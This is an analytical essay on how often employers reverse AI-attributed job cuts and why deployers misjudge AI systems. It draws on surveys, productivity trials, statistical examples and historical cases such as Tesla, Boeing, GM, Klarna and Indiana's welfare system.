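Orgvue's 2025 survey measured regret about AI-related redundancies, though it is often cited as evidence of reversals. Of the leaders who had made people redundant because of AI, 55% (about 21% of everyone surveyed) admitted making wrong decisions about those redundancies. A leader might regret cutting too many people, cutting the wrong ones or handling the cuts badly, but none of these regrets means that the company invited anyone back.

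According to the Washington Times, the research firm Forrester estimated that 55% of employers regretted AI-related layoffs. Orgvue reported the same percentage, so this may be Orgvue's number repeated rather than a second piece of evidence.

A year later, Orgvue's *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026) reported that 35% of AI projects had failed and another 43% were still in pilot. Elsewhere, it gives the total, 78%, as the share of *organisations* that have had a project fail or get stuck. Both claims can be true only if most organisations have a single project, or if an organisation's projects tend to succeed or fail together. If each organisation ran three independent projects and 78% of projects failed or stalled, about 99% of organisations would have at least one that did (1 − 0.22³ ≈ 0.99).

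Neither version measures reversals. A project can fail before anyone loses a job, and a pilot may still succeed.

Orgvue and Robert Half both benefit if employers come to believe that hasty AI cuts are an expensive mistake. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, and its 2026 report attributes high-profile AI failures to poor workforce design rather than the technology. Robert Half supplies people to fill restored posts. Their figures may still be accurate, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between researchers without a commercial interest.

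### What personnel records show

Personnel records don't depend on what managers remember or want to admit. Visier, a workplace data platform provider, examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies worldwide. The companies later rehired about 5.3% of the employees they had laid off, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*.

The headline overstates Visier's data, which covered people who had lost their jobs for any reason. The rehiring rate had been fairly stable since 2018, years before companies could have attributed job cuts to chatbots. It had risen recently, but Visier's Andrea Derler said it was hard to tell why.

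The low rate doesn't show that AI cuts last, either. Only 4.5% of the job cuts that Challenger recorded in 2025 were attributed to AI. If employers rehired a third of those people and 5% of everyone else, the overall rate would be about 6.3%, so even a very high rate of AI reversals would raise Visier's figure by little more than one percentage point. Visier's records also omit every case in which the employer filled the restored job with someone new. Visier would have to separate AI-attributed layoffs from the rest, and track jobs as well as people, to measure how often AI cuts are reversed.

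### Could AI have replaced 30 million Americans?

SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, paid the research firm Propeller Insights to survey 2,036 employed adults online in June and July 2026, according to *AI Rebounding* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Of the 1,029 American respondents, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them to return, as did 13% of the 1,007 British respondents.

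The 19.1% figure for workers invited back after losing work to AI is a share of all the Americans in the survey, including those AI never replaced. The headline of Hong's article presents it as nearly 20% of just those American workers whom AI replaced, which is a much smaller claim. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so the survey figure would mean that some 31 million people had lost work to AI and been invited back.

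Challenger counted about 55,000 AI-attributed cuts in 2025, and about 185,000 from the start of 2023 to the end of July 2026, when SHL's survey finished. SHL's figure implies 31 million, more than 160 times as many. Challenger hears of only about one layoff in twenty, but even multiplying its count by 20 gives only 3.7 million, an eighth of 31 million.

A comparison with all layoffs gives a similar answer. At 1.9 million a month, American employers would have made about 82 million layoffs and discharges over those 43 months. For SHL's figure to be right, more than a third of those would have to be AI replacements that the employer later tried to reverse. If Visier's 5.3% applied to the whole country, only about 4.3 million people would have returned to their old employer for any reason. Refusals are unlikely to explain the difference. SHL counted invitations rather than returns, but only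 8% of the replaced workers said they would refuse under all circumstances.

The wording of the question may explain more of it. SmarterArticles describes these respondents as having been "laid off or replaced" by AI. A worker whose employer gave some of their tasks to a chatbot and later returned them could reasonably answer yes without having lost a job. Wilkins, in *Research Finds That AI Has Already Replaced Work for 20 Percent*, reports a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in which one in five full-time American workers said AI had taken over parts of their job. That share is close to SHL's, and some of SHL's respondents may also have meant that AI took over parts of their job.

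Mistaken answers are another likely cause, because they distort survey results most when the real event is rare. If one worker in 200 had truly been replaced and asked back, and 15% of the others wrongly answered yes because they misread the question or clicked carelessly, about 15% of respondents would report the experience, and nearly all of them would be wrong. SHL's margin of error of five percentage points covers only sampling error. Respondents aged 18 to 24 were especially likely to report being replaced and asked back, at 24%, although they have had the least time for this to happen.

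Some of the gap could also be real, because freelancers and temporary workers may lose hours to AI and regain them without any announcement. But there would have to be tens of millions of such workers to explain the gap.

Another limitation is that SHL surveyed only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had been replaced by AI and was still out of work. Even if every answer was accurate, the survey couldn't show the share of replaced workers whose employers ask them back.

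### Forecasts that look like findings

Articles about rehiring often cite these surveys alongside forecasts from Gartner, which has published at least three. In December 2025 it predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting major AI-driven workforce cuts would abandon those plans. In February 2026 it predicted that by 2027 half of the *companies* that had attributed cuts to AI would rehire for similar work. In October it predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the *employees* whom AI had replaced.

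The December forecast isn't about reversals, since an employer that drops its plans has nobody to rehire. The other two are easy to confuse but compatible, because half of the companies could rehire some people even if most of the workers who lost their jobs never return.

None of these forecasts shows how much rehiring has already happened. Gartner's February announcement cites the survey of 321 service leaders, of whom only about 64 had cut staff because of AI, and gives no figures on how many had rehired. The October forecast also assumes that organisations won't overhaul their workforce planning, and Gartner has introduced a framework to help them do that.

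### Is AI an excuse for cuts?

Some of the cuts in Challenger's count may have had little to do with AI, because the firm doesn't verify the reasons employers give, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

Laid-off workers provide the best evidence that employers exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. In the first quarter of 2026, Gallup asked unemployed people who had been laid off to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs. Only 1% named AI or automation as the main reason, James and Pendell report, but employers have cited AI for about a fifth of the cuts they announced in 2026.

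Several things other than dishonesty could explain part of that difference. Challenger's list mostly covers employers large enough to make the news, while Gallup surveyed people who had worked for all kinds of employers. Most of them had lost their jobs before AI-attributed cuts became more common in 2026. James and Pendell add that many workers mentioned restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role, and AI may have influenced those decisions without employers telling them. Survey results also depend on the question asked. In a 2025 survey by Huntr, which makes an AI tool for writing résumés, 13% of job seekers said they had lost jobs to AI, according to The Washington Times.

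Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that labour data don't show AI replacing workers on a large scale. This is good evidence against the most dramatic claims, but it can't show whether employers are being honest when they attribute job cuts to AI. The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in 2026 amount to less than 0.1% of American jobs, so AI could have caused all of them without visibly affecting national employment.

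Employers have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, because investors are likely to prefer a company that is modernising to one that is short of customers. Derler called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs", and Gartner's view that the economy influenced most recent cuts also suggests exaggeration. But many employers still admit to ordinary business trouble. In November 2026, the reason they gave most often was market and economic conditions, which they cited for 33% of cuts, compared with 28% for AI.

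Employers probably overstate AI's part in some job cuts, but nobody has shown how many. The best clue may be the company's plan. If it lists the tasks AI will take over and how much work that will save, outsiders can check the claim, as the union did at Commonwealth Bank. A plan that lists no tasks looks much more like ordinary cost-cutting.

Cuts falsely attributed to AI could make the measured reversal rate higher or lower than the true rate. Suppose employers attribute 100 job cuts to AI, though 40 were really due to a slump, and later refill 32 of the 100 posts, giving a measured reversal rate of 32%. If 20 of those 32 were slump cuts, employers reversed only 12 of the 60 real AI cuts, or 20%. If only 4 were slump cuts, employers reversed 28 of the 60, or 47%.

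### What data would give a true rate?

To measure the reversal rate properly, researchers would have to start with the jobs that employers cut, not with the companies willing to talk about rehiring. For each job, they would need a record from the time of the cut of which tasks the employer expected AI to do. They could then use system logs to check whether the AI had done those tasks. This would remove most false attributions from the count.

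The researchers would next follow the tasks through payroll records, job advertisements and contracts with outside suppliers. A search for the old job title would miss people rehired under a new one, and payroll records alone would miss work that had moved to a contractor. They would also need to measure the workload, because a company that restores ten posts after its orders double may have judged its AI correctly.

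Employers refill some jobs after any layoff, so the refill rate for AI-related cuts means little unless it is compared with the rate for similar jobs that the same companies cut for other reasons. Suppose that within two years, employers refill 30% of the jobs they cut because of AI. If they also refill 25% of the other jobs, AI accounts for at most a small part of the rehiring. If they refill only 5% of the others, misjudgment of AI's capabilities becomes a much better explanation, although researchers would still have to rule out differences between the jobs.

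A reversal rate also has to allow every post the same amount of time to be refilled. Two-thirds of the AI-attributed cuts Challenger has counted since 2023 were announced in the first eleven months of 2026, including 20,992 in November alone. Most employers have hardly had time to find out whether they were wrong, so a rate calculated now would probably be too low. A two-year rate for the November cuts won't be available until the end of 2028.

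## Why do deployers overestimate what a system can do?

Researchers know more about why people expect too much of AI than about how often employers reverse job cuts. Some of the causes are habits of thought, while others are statistical and can mislead even a deployer that tests a system carefully and honestly. But companies can also automate too much without overestimating AI, and some employers underestimate it.

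### Judging a machine like a person

If a job applicant can solve university physics problems, an employer can safely assume that they can add. People's skills tend to go together, so an employer can learn a lot from a short interview. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people make this kind of inference about AI.

In an online survey, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 sets of tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, so people don't assume that a model with one skill has every other skill. When participants did revise their estimates, they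 did so in fairly predictable ways.

These inferences often failed because skills that usually go together in people don't necessarily go together in a model. Llama-2, one of the models in the study, calculated an economic quantity correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players' positions in one question about a football match but lost track in an almost identical one. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that Llama-2 would answer the other question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

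A more capable model can therefore perform worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. Users may soon learn to give the arithmetic model only arithmetic. When they see the other model solve a hard calculus problem, they may trust it with all their mathematics, and more of its answers will be wrong.

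Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing the answers of eight models with people's expectations, which they simulated from the survey data. If a person has confidence *b* that a model will answer correctly, the model scores *b* for a right answer and α(1 − *b*) for a wrong one. The weight α is higher when errors are more serious. The researchers then scaled the average score to lie between 0 and 1.

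When α was 1, which suits a user who will rely on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When α was 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% confident, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, below the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much smaller model.

At that strictest setting, the score almost entirely reflects people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score implies that people would have been about 62% confident in its wrong answers, compared with 61% for Alpaca. This suggests that people were no better at anticipating the errors of a strong model than those of a weak one. It is only weak evidence that GPT-4 misled people more, because the difference is one percentage point in a simulation with 500 pairs of questions.

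The participants saw only one answer at a time, and they were not managers deciding whether to buy a system. The models are also long out of date. Newer ones make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, but their abilities are still uneven.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures this unevenness in the company's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. From August to mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded without human help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. They succeeded on only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

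A manager who had watched the agents look after training runs for a month might also have them write this other code, as they would a trusted engineer. The agents would then fail or need help on three out of four tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that they failed 75% of the tasks, but this is an overstatement because they may have completed some of them after a person stepped in.

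### What a clean pilot can't rule out

A pilot usually covers far fewer cases than the real job. If a system fails independently in each case with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So a system that handled 300 trial cases without a mistake could still fail 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

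At 100,000 cases a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a month. That is close to the highest plausible rate given the pilot's results, and the true rate is probably lower. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the pilot, the expected rate after it is about 0.33%, or about 330 failures a month, even though the pilot had none. A deployer that could tolerate only ten failures a month would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be as sure of staying below ten as the pilot allows it to be of staying below 1,000.

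This calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure in the pilot. If reviewers catch only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 2%.

It also assumes that the pilot's cases are a random sample of the real ones. Deployers often have a good reason to start with easy cases, because mistakes there do less harm, but the results then reveal little about *exceptions*, which are cases outside the routine work that a system handles well. Suppose 5% of real cases are exceptions, the pilot includes none of them, and the system gets half of them wrong. It will fail 2,500 times a month on exceptions alone, and running more easy cases in the pilot would not have revealed the problem.

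Tests of AI programming tools have had a similar weakness. The test tasks are usually self-contained and need little background knowledge, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They cite an experiment that found a 56% speed-up when programmers used AI to write a very basic web server. Few programmers spend their days on work like that, and the AI's training data probably included many similar servers.

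### Picking the winner

A company may test AI on several tasks and automate the one the AI does best. Choosing a task this way makes it look more promising than it is.

Suppose a company tests a system on ten tasks, and the system's true success rate is 70% on all of them. With about 21 test cases per task, each measured rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10 percentage points. By chance, some tasks will score around 60% and others around 80%. The highest of ten such results is, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the highest-scoring task will seem to have a success rate of about 85%.

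The company will then expect 15 failures in every 100 cases and get 30, even though the system works as well as it did in the test.

Deployers can correct this overestimate by testing the best-scoring task again on new cases, which would on average give the true figure of 70%. Using 84 cases per task instead of 21 in the first round would help less. It would halve the standard error, but the best result would still average about 78%.

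Tasks also differ in difficulty, so the top-scoring task usually does have a higher true success rate than average. If true success rates vary about as much as the chance errors in the scores, roughly half of that task's lead over the average is real. The company is then right to choose it, but the system will probably succeed less often than the score suggests.

The same thing happens when a buyer compares ten suppliers, or a board hears ten proposals and backs the one with the most optimistic forecast. Zillow had a related problem, because homeowners were more likely to accept its offers when it had overvalued their homes. Without the deployers' original test results, it is hard to say how much this kind of selection has contributed to recent AI reversals.

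### Work that isn't in the plan

A company that plans from job descriptions leaves unlisted work out of its staffing figures as well as its tests. If ten clerks each work 40 hours a week and spend eight of those hours on unlisted tasks, such as chasing missing forms, a system that does all the listed work perfectly will seem able to replace all ten. But it will leave 80 hours of work undone each week, enough for two full-time clerks. GM's accounts similarly included the workers it removed from the line but left out the technicians it had to add.

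Hidden work is the cause of overestimation best supported by past reversals. Boeing's mechanics adjusted panels that didn't quite fit, Indiana's caseworkers noticed missing documents, and Ford's veteran engineers remembered how similar parts had failed. Each deployer learned how much this work mattered only after it had begun to rely on a system that couldn't do it.

Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies also overlook work such as sensing people's moods, holding impromptu meetings and building trust within a team. Some of this work may not need replacing. If AI took over everything a team does, nobody would have to maintain morale, but someone would still have to chase missing forms. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, said that organisations don't spend enough time finding out how their work gets done and where people add value.

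Executives may be especially likely to miss hidden work because they are furthest from it. Orgvue's *Unintentional decision-making sets up AI deployments to fail* (2026) describes a survey of 1,166 senior decision-makers. In it, 74% of executives thought AI was highly likely to transform their organisation within 12 months, compared with 47% of senior managers. And 89% of senior leaders admitted relying on instinct for key decisions.

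The senior managers may have understood the work better, or they may have been protecting their departments. Orgvue published the results in March 2026, so it is too early to tell which group was right. Orgvue also has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem.

### Feeling faster

Employees can be wrong about whether a system helps them, even when they have just done the work themselves, so asking them may not resolve a deployer's doubts about its pilot.

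The best evidence comes from a trial that Becker and colleagues ran in early 2025 at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, with equal odds.

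Tasks took the programmers 19% longer on average with AI. They had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The trial was small, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the programmers were working on large projects they already knew very well. AI tools have also improved greatly since then.

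METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too.

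The 18% is close to the 20% that the original programmers, months earlier, had wrongly believed they were saving. Their estimate may have been roughly right for the tools that came next.

Self-reported speedups are still much larger than those measured in trials. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That would cut the time a task takes by 67%, compared with 4% or 18% in the second trial. Some of the difference may be real, since the survey covered different people and newer tools. But METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work, and was confident that the two with public results had both exaggerated.

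The same survey suggests one reason speed misleads people. Respondents said that AI had raised the *value* of their work by a median of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. A researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but without AI they might never have bothered to build it.

This difference matters to a manager deciding how many people to keep. If a team of 30 says it works three times as fast, the manager might conclude that ten people are enough. But matching the team's previous results would take 15 people if each person's work is only twice as valuable as before, and 22 if it is 1.4 times as valuable.

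EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher, asked a hypothetical question, said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. That is within METR's range, although both figures depend on people's impressions of their own work.

### Could firms automate too much with perfect foresight?

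Companies can automate too much even when they don't overestimate AI. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a market in which every firm knows exactly what AI can do and what will happen when it replaces workers. The firms still automate more than is good for them, because the workers they lay off are also their customers.

In the paper's example, a person does a task for $100 and AI does it for $30, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost $100 from a new job or benefits, which leaves their income $70 lower. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automated the task bears only $3.50 of that loss, and its rivals bear the other $31.50.

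Each firm automates its easiest tasks first, and every further task costs more to integrate. Suppose integrating the next task costs $1 for each percent of tasks the firm has already automated. Before that cost, the firm gains $66.50 from each task ($70 minus its $3.50 share of the loss), so it stops when it has automated 66.5% of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would subtract the whole $35 loss from the $70 and stop at 35%.

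In general, each firm automates (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, where *s* is the saving per task, ℓ is the demand loss, *N* is the number of firms and *k* is the rate at which the integration cost rises. The best rate for all the firms together is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. A monopoly would choose this rate because it bears the whole loss. With many firms, each one ignores its tiny share of the loss and automates 70% of its tasks, twice the best rate.

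A firm that automated less would give up savings and still lose customers because of its rivals' layoffs. Each firm therefore does best to automate 66.5% of its tasks, whatever the others do, and an agreement to stop at 35% would collapse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider six policies and conclude that only a tax on automation would solve the problem.

The trap depends heavily on how much of their wages workers spend in their own industry. Few car workers spend half their wages on cars. If workers spent 5% instead of half, the ten firms would automate just under 70% of their tasks, only slightly more than the 66.5% that would be best for them. The argument is more plausible for an economy as a whole, where workers spend most of their earnings at one business or another.

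The trap can therefore explain why firms automate too much even if they don't overestimate AI, but it can't explain why they go back. The basic model assumes that AI does every task as well as a person, so no firm ever discovers a fall in quality, and no firm acting alone could gain by returning work to people. Boeing's rework and Klarna's complaints about quality don't fit that assumption, so misjudged capability is still the better explanation for reversals like these.

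### Employers who expect too little

Some employers underestimate what machines can do. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, asking what share of the core tasks in four jobs could be automated. The advisers' estimates were significantly lower than the ratings from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which are 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

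Brüll and colleagues then showed the ratings to a random selection of the advisers. Those who saw them raised their estimates, especially for clerks and assistants, and expected higher revenue and profits. They also became more likely to plan staff training, but they didn't change their hiring plans or the number of jobs they advertised.

But the advisers may not have been as wrong as they seem, because the ratings measure technical feasibility rather than how well a system performs. Each rating is the share of a job's core tasks that a computer could do, with every task counted equally. A job with five core tasks gets 60% if a computer could do three of them, even if those three take up only a fifth of the working day. The ratings also leave out tasks that aren't on the official list, and an adviser who gave a low estimate may have been thinking of those.

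The 100% rating for tax clerks shows how far feasibility can be from practice. Ordinary accounting software could already support nearly all of their listed tasks before generative AI, yet German firms have struggled for years to find enough clerks.

Brüll and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. This is better evidence of underestimation because it concerns a system's actual predictions.

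Employers can also underestimate AI because their information is old. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in March 2026, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increase may not all reflect better agents. Even so, a company that tested a coding agent in March and rejected it would have good reason to test again.

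### Do managers know which tasks are hard?

If managers judged AI the same way they judge people, they might assume that a system good at routine work could soon be given harder work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms that summer to test whether managers judge AI and people differently.

The researchers asked managers to imagine that their firm needed more capacity for work that junior employees usually do. About half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks such as data maintenance and recurring customer enquiries. The rest read about tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context, such as more complex enquiries. All the managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

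Managers gave an average rating of 3.2 for the standardised tasks and about half a point less for the complex ones (0.54 after adjusting for differences between firms). Complexity also raised their rating of the importance of human checking, but only by 0.15 points, partly because that rating was already 4.3 out of 5 for the standardised tasks.

Managers evidently don't think AI can do every task equally well, but the questionnaire told them which tasks needed judgement. In a real company, somebody has to find that out. Customer service may look like a series of recurring enquiries until a system has to handle the unusual ones. A task that is simple for people may also be hard for a machine, as Tesla discovered with its fibreglass mats.

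The survey measured intentions, so it can't show whether managers knew how much worse AI would do on the complex tasks. Task complexity explained less than 4% of the variation in their willingness to use AI. Managers who often used AI were 0.39 points more willing to choose it over a new employee. They may have learned what it can do or been enthusiasts from the start.

### Following rivals

Some companies may deploy AI because their competitors have it, without any clear belief about what it can do. In Orgvue's 2026 survey of 1,163 senior decision-makers, 57% said they had deployed AI because competitors had. Elsewhere, Orgvue says this was the main reason for 57%, which is a much stronger claim. The respondents all worked for organisations with at least several hundred employees. Deploying AI also doesn't necessarily mean cutting staff.

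Public announcements add to the pressure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the financial technology company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A board that hears this may worry more about adopting AI too late than about misjudging what it can do.

Companies may copy each other in this way because they treat a rival's decision as information. The copying is not evidence for the layoff trap, because in the basic version of that model, a firm's best level of automation doesn't depend on what its rivals do.

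Copying a rival's decision to automate can be sensible if the rival tested the system carefully. But if five banks adopt the same voice bot one after another, and only one of the first four ran a proper trial, the fifth may still count four separate endorsements. It has the result of only one trial, from a bank whose customers may ask easier questions.

Competitive pressure also leaves less time for testing. A company that needs 30,000 failure-free trials to be confident in a system may settle for 300 if a rival has already announced a launch.

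## Which failures force a reversal, and how soon are they noticed?

A failure that a short trial misses will appear once the system is doing real work, but it may not end the deployment. Some deployers have reversed their automation within months, others only after years. Sorting failures by how they end a deployment, rather than by what goes wrong in the system, helps explain these differences.

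### How deployments end

The easiest failure to see is output below target, as when Tesla missed its weekly production figure. A system may also produce enough, but so badly that people have to redo the work, as Boeing's mechanics did. Or it may handle routine cases and leave the exceptions to a staff that is now too small or too poorly organised to handle them. That happened in Indiana, which cancelled its contract with IBM after complaints about long waits, lost documents and improper rejections, according to WFYI (2018).

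Technicians, checkers and running costs can also cancel what automation saves. Two new GM plants in and around Detroit had the latest robots. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported in late 1986 that the plants employed substantially more people and were less productive than many older factories run by GM's American rivals.

The pressure can come from outside, when customers refuse to deal with the system, a union or court challenges it, or it does such serious harm that the deployer has to stop. Customer refusal alone hasn't ended any of the deployments described so far. Taco Bell came closest, but it only reconsidered where to use its system.

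### A 60% saving that is really 18%

Exceptions and running costs can cancel a saving without anyone noticing, because the usual reports leave them out. If a company takes 10,000 calls a week and its new bot closes 6,000 of them, the company seems to have saved 60% of the work.

Of the 6,000 callers whose calls the bot closed, 1,500 didn't get what they needed. They ring back, and each takes an agent twice the usual time because the agent has to undo the bot's answer first. That is as much work as 3,000 ordinary calls. The 4,000 calls the bot never closed last 30% longer than average because the bot took the easy ones, so they are as much work as 5,200 ordinary calls. The staff therefore still have 8,200 calls' worth of work out of the original 10,000, and the true saving is 18%.

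The company could report any of three figures. The bot closed 60% of calls, the number of calls agents answered fell 45% (from 10,000 to 5,500), and the total time agents spent on the phone fell 18%. Only the last figure measures how much the agents' workload fell. If the company had 100 agents and kept 40 to match the first figure, those 40 would face the work of 82, and the queue would grow every week.

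Even the 18% saving may disappear. If an ordinary call costs $5 in wages, the company saves $9,000 a week, which a bot costing $1.50 for each call it closes would use up. Even if the bot were free, there would be no saving if 2,400 callers rang back instead of 1,500.

The mistake is easier to make because customers don't call back right away. If the bot closes a call today and the customer rings back next week, the phone system may log that as a new call. A manager who decides on job cuts after the first few days will see the closed calls but few of the repeat ones.

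### How long did each deployer take?

The table lists the main failure that forced each reversal, although most cases involved several. The time runs from the system's first real use to the first clear decision to go back, so it excludes the years some deployers then spent on repairs and lawsuits.

| Deployer and system | Main failure | Who paid first | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, voice bot | Union challenge | Workers | Under 3 months |
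| Tesla, Model 3 line | Output below target | Tesla | 9 months |
| Klarna, AI assistant | Defects (poor answers) | Customers | About 15 months |
| Michigan, fraud program | Serious harm | Benefit claimants | 22 months |
| Indiana, welfare system | Exceptions that swamped staff | Benefit applicants | 23 months |
| Zillow, home pricing | Defects (overpriced offers) | Zillow | Over 2 years (abandoned) |
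| McDonald's, order-taker with IBM | Defects (wrong orders) | McDonald's | About 3 years |
| Boeing, fuselage robots | Defects and rework | Boeing | 3½ to 4 years |
| GM, factory automation | Indirect labour and running costs | GM | About 5 years |
| Ford, quality tools | Defects | Ford and car buyers | Unknown |
| Taco Bell, order-taker | Customer refusal | Taco Bell | No full reversal by August 2025 |

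Some of these dates are debatable. Tesla's nine months run from July 2017, when, according to Fortune (2018), it began delivering the Model 3, to Musk's admission in April 2018. GM's five years cover its whole spending programme, from 1981 to the first cutbacks in late 1986, because nobody recorded when Hamtramck removed its worst machines.

### Do deployers correct the errors that cost them money first?

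One would expect a deployer to act quickly when a failure is immediate and costs it money, and slowly when the harm comes later or falls on somebody else. Tesla fits this pattern well, and so does Michigan, because its errors brought money in. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after the program started, according to the Wisconsin Law Review. Some of that presumably came from people who had committed fraud. But the University of Michigan (2024) lists raising revenue among the program's aims, so an official who watched only the fund would have thought the program was doing well.

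Across the table as a whole, deployers did not reverse sooner when they bore the losses from their own errors. The five that bore them took a median of at least three years, compared with about a year and a half for the four whose errors first harmed workers, customers or benefit claimants.

This is partly because some failures do the deployer very little harm. McDonald's was only running a small test, so it could keep trying for three years. Indiana was processing applications from more than half of its counties, and federal officials and the press soon learned of the damage.

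The table also leaves out every failure that nobody noticed. Suppose ten agencies run faulty systems that harm only their clients. Four notice and reverse the automation within two years, and the other six never do. A table of known reversals would contain only those four, so agencies would seem to correct such errors within two years. A company that loses money on each error is more likely to find out eventually, so the missing cases probably make deployers that harm other people look quicker to correct errors than they are.

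The time to reversal is more useful when split into how long the deployer took to notice the failure and how long it then took to act. Most of these deployers had good evidence of trouble within a year. Indiana's problems were obvious in its first 12 counties. In Michigan, Government Technology reported that records released under the state's freedom of information law show officials should have known about the program's data problem more than a year before they stopped using it without human checks. They should therefore have known within about ten months of the launch. Boeing first used its robots on the 777 in the autumn of 2015, and by the next July the vice president in charge was calling the process "really hard", according to AIN's *Boeing Confronts Challenges of 777 Automation Push* (2016).

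The long delays mostly came after the trouble was plain. Michigan then took at least another year to act, Indiana nearly two and Boeing about three. Zillow, however, closed its home-buying business about a month after the end of its disastrous quarter.

Deployers are expected to reverse sooner when they bear the losses themselves, and the cases fit this pattern better when the delay is counted from when the failure was noticed. Zillow and Tesla paid for their own errors and were among the quickest to act. Commonwealth Bank is still an exception, because the harm fell on its workers and it reversed the cuts within weeks. But those workers had a union that could take the bank to a tribunal. Indiana's applicants could appeal only one at a time, and many of Michigan's claimants learned they had been accused of fraud too late to appeal.

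### Why did GM and Boeing carry on?

GM is the hardest case to fit to the pattern, because the company itself was paying for the failure and kept spending after its own reports described the problem.

The people who could have stopped the spending did not necessarily lose when the company did. The Tuck School of Business examined GM's board and found that company insiders held almost a quarter of the seats in 1982 and as many as 41% by 1986. Three in five of the outside directors owned fewer than 1,000 GM shares, and the directors had about eight other outside commitments each. Nearly all the outsiders also served with a GM colleague on another board or charity, so a quarrel at GM could have affected their work there too. A retired director said that "unanimity on this board is assumed".

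GM did retreat where a failure threatened a deadline. It had planned to build its next family cars, code-named GM10, without a fixed assembly line. Robot carriers would take each car body between independent work stations, so a faulty car could wait for repair without holding up the rest. The computers and carriers still had many bugs, and the cars were going to be late. GM's executives and engineers then went back to "the most recent production method that worked", a source at the company told The Christian Science Monitor. GM dropped the system before it had built any of the cars, so this was not strictly a reversal, but it shows that the same managers could give up on a machine to avoid missing a launch.

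GM was also running short of money. It lost $338.5 million on its American new-car business in the third quarter of 1986 and was on course to exceed its capital budget by $2 billion. It halved the planned initial workforce at its new Saturn factory in Tennessee and cut planned initial output from 500,000 cars a year to 200,000. Saturn's president said that the factory couldn't start with a "big-bang approach". GM had taken about five years to reach the conclusion that Toyota's managers at NUMMI had started with.

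Boeing's persistence is easier to defend. It was introducing the robots on the existing 777 partly to prepare for the new 777X, so trouble on the old aircraft could count as practice for the next one. Jason Clark, the vice president, told AIN that Boeing would have adopted the technology twenty or thirty years earlier if it had been easy. That may well be true, but it is hard to test. Managers who expect a new system to be difficult won't treat difficulty alone as a reason to stop unless they decide beforehand how much rework is too much.

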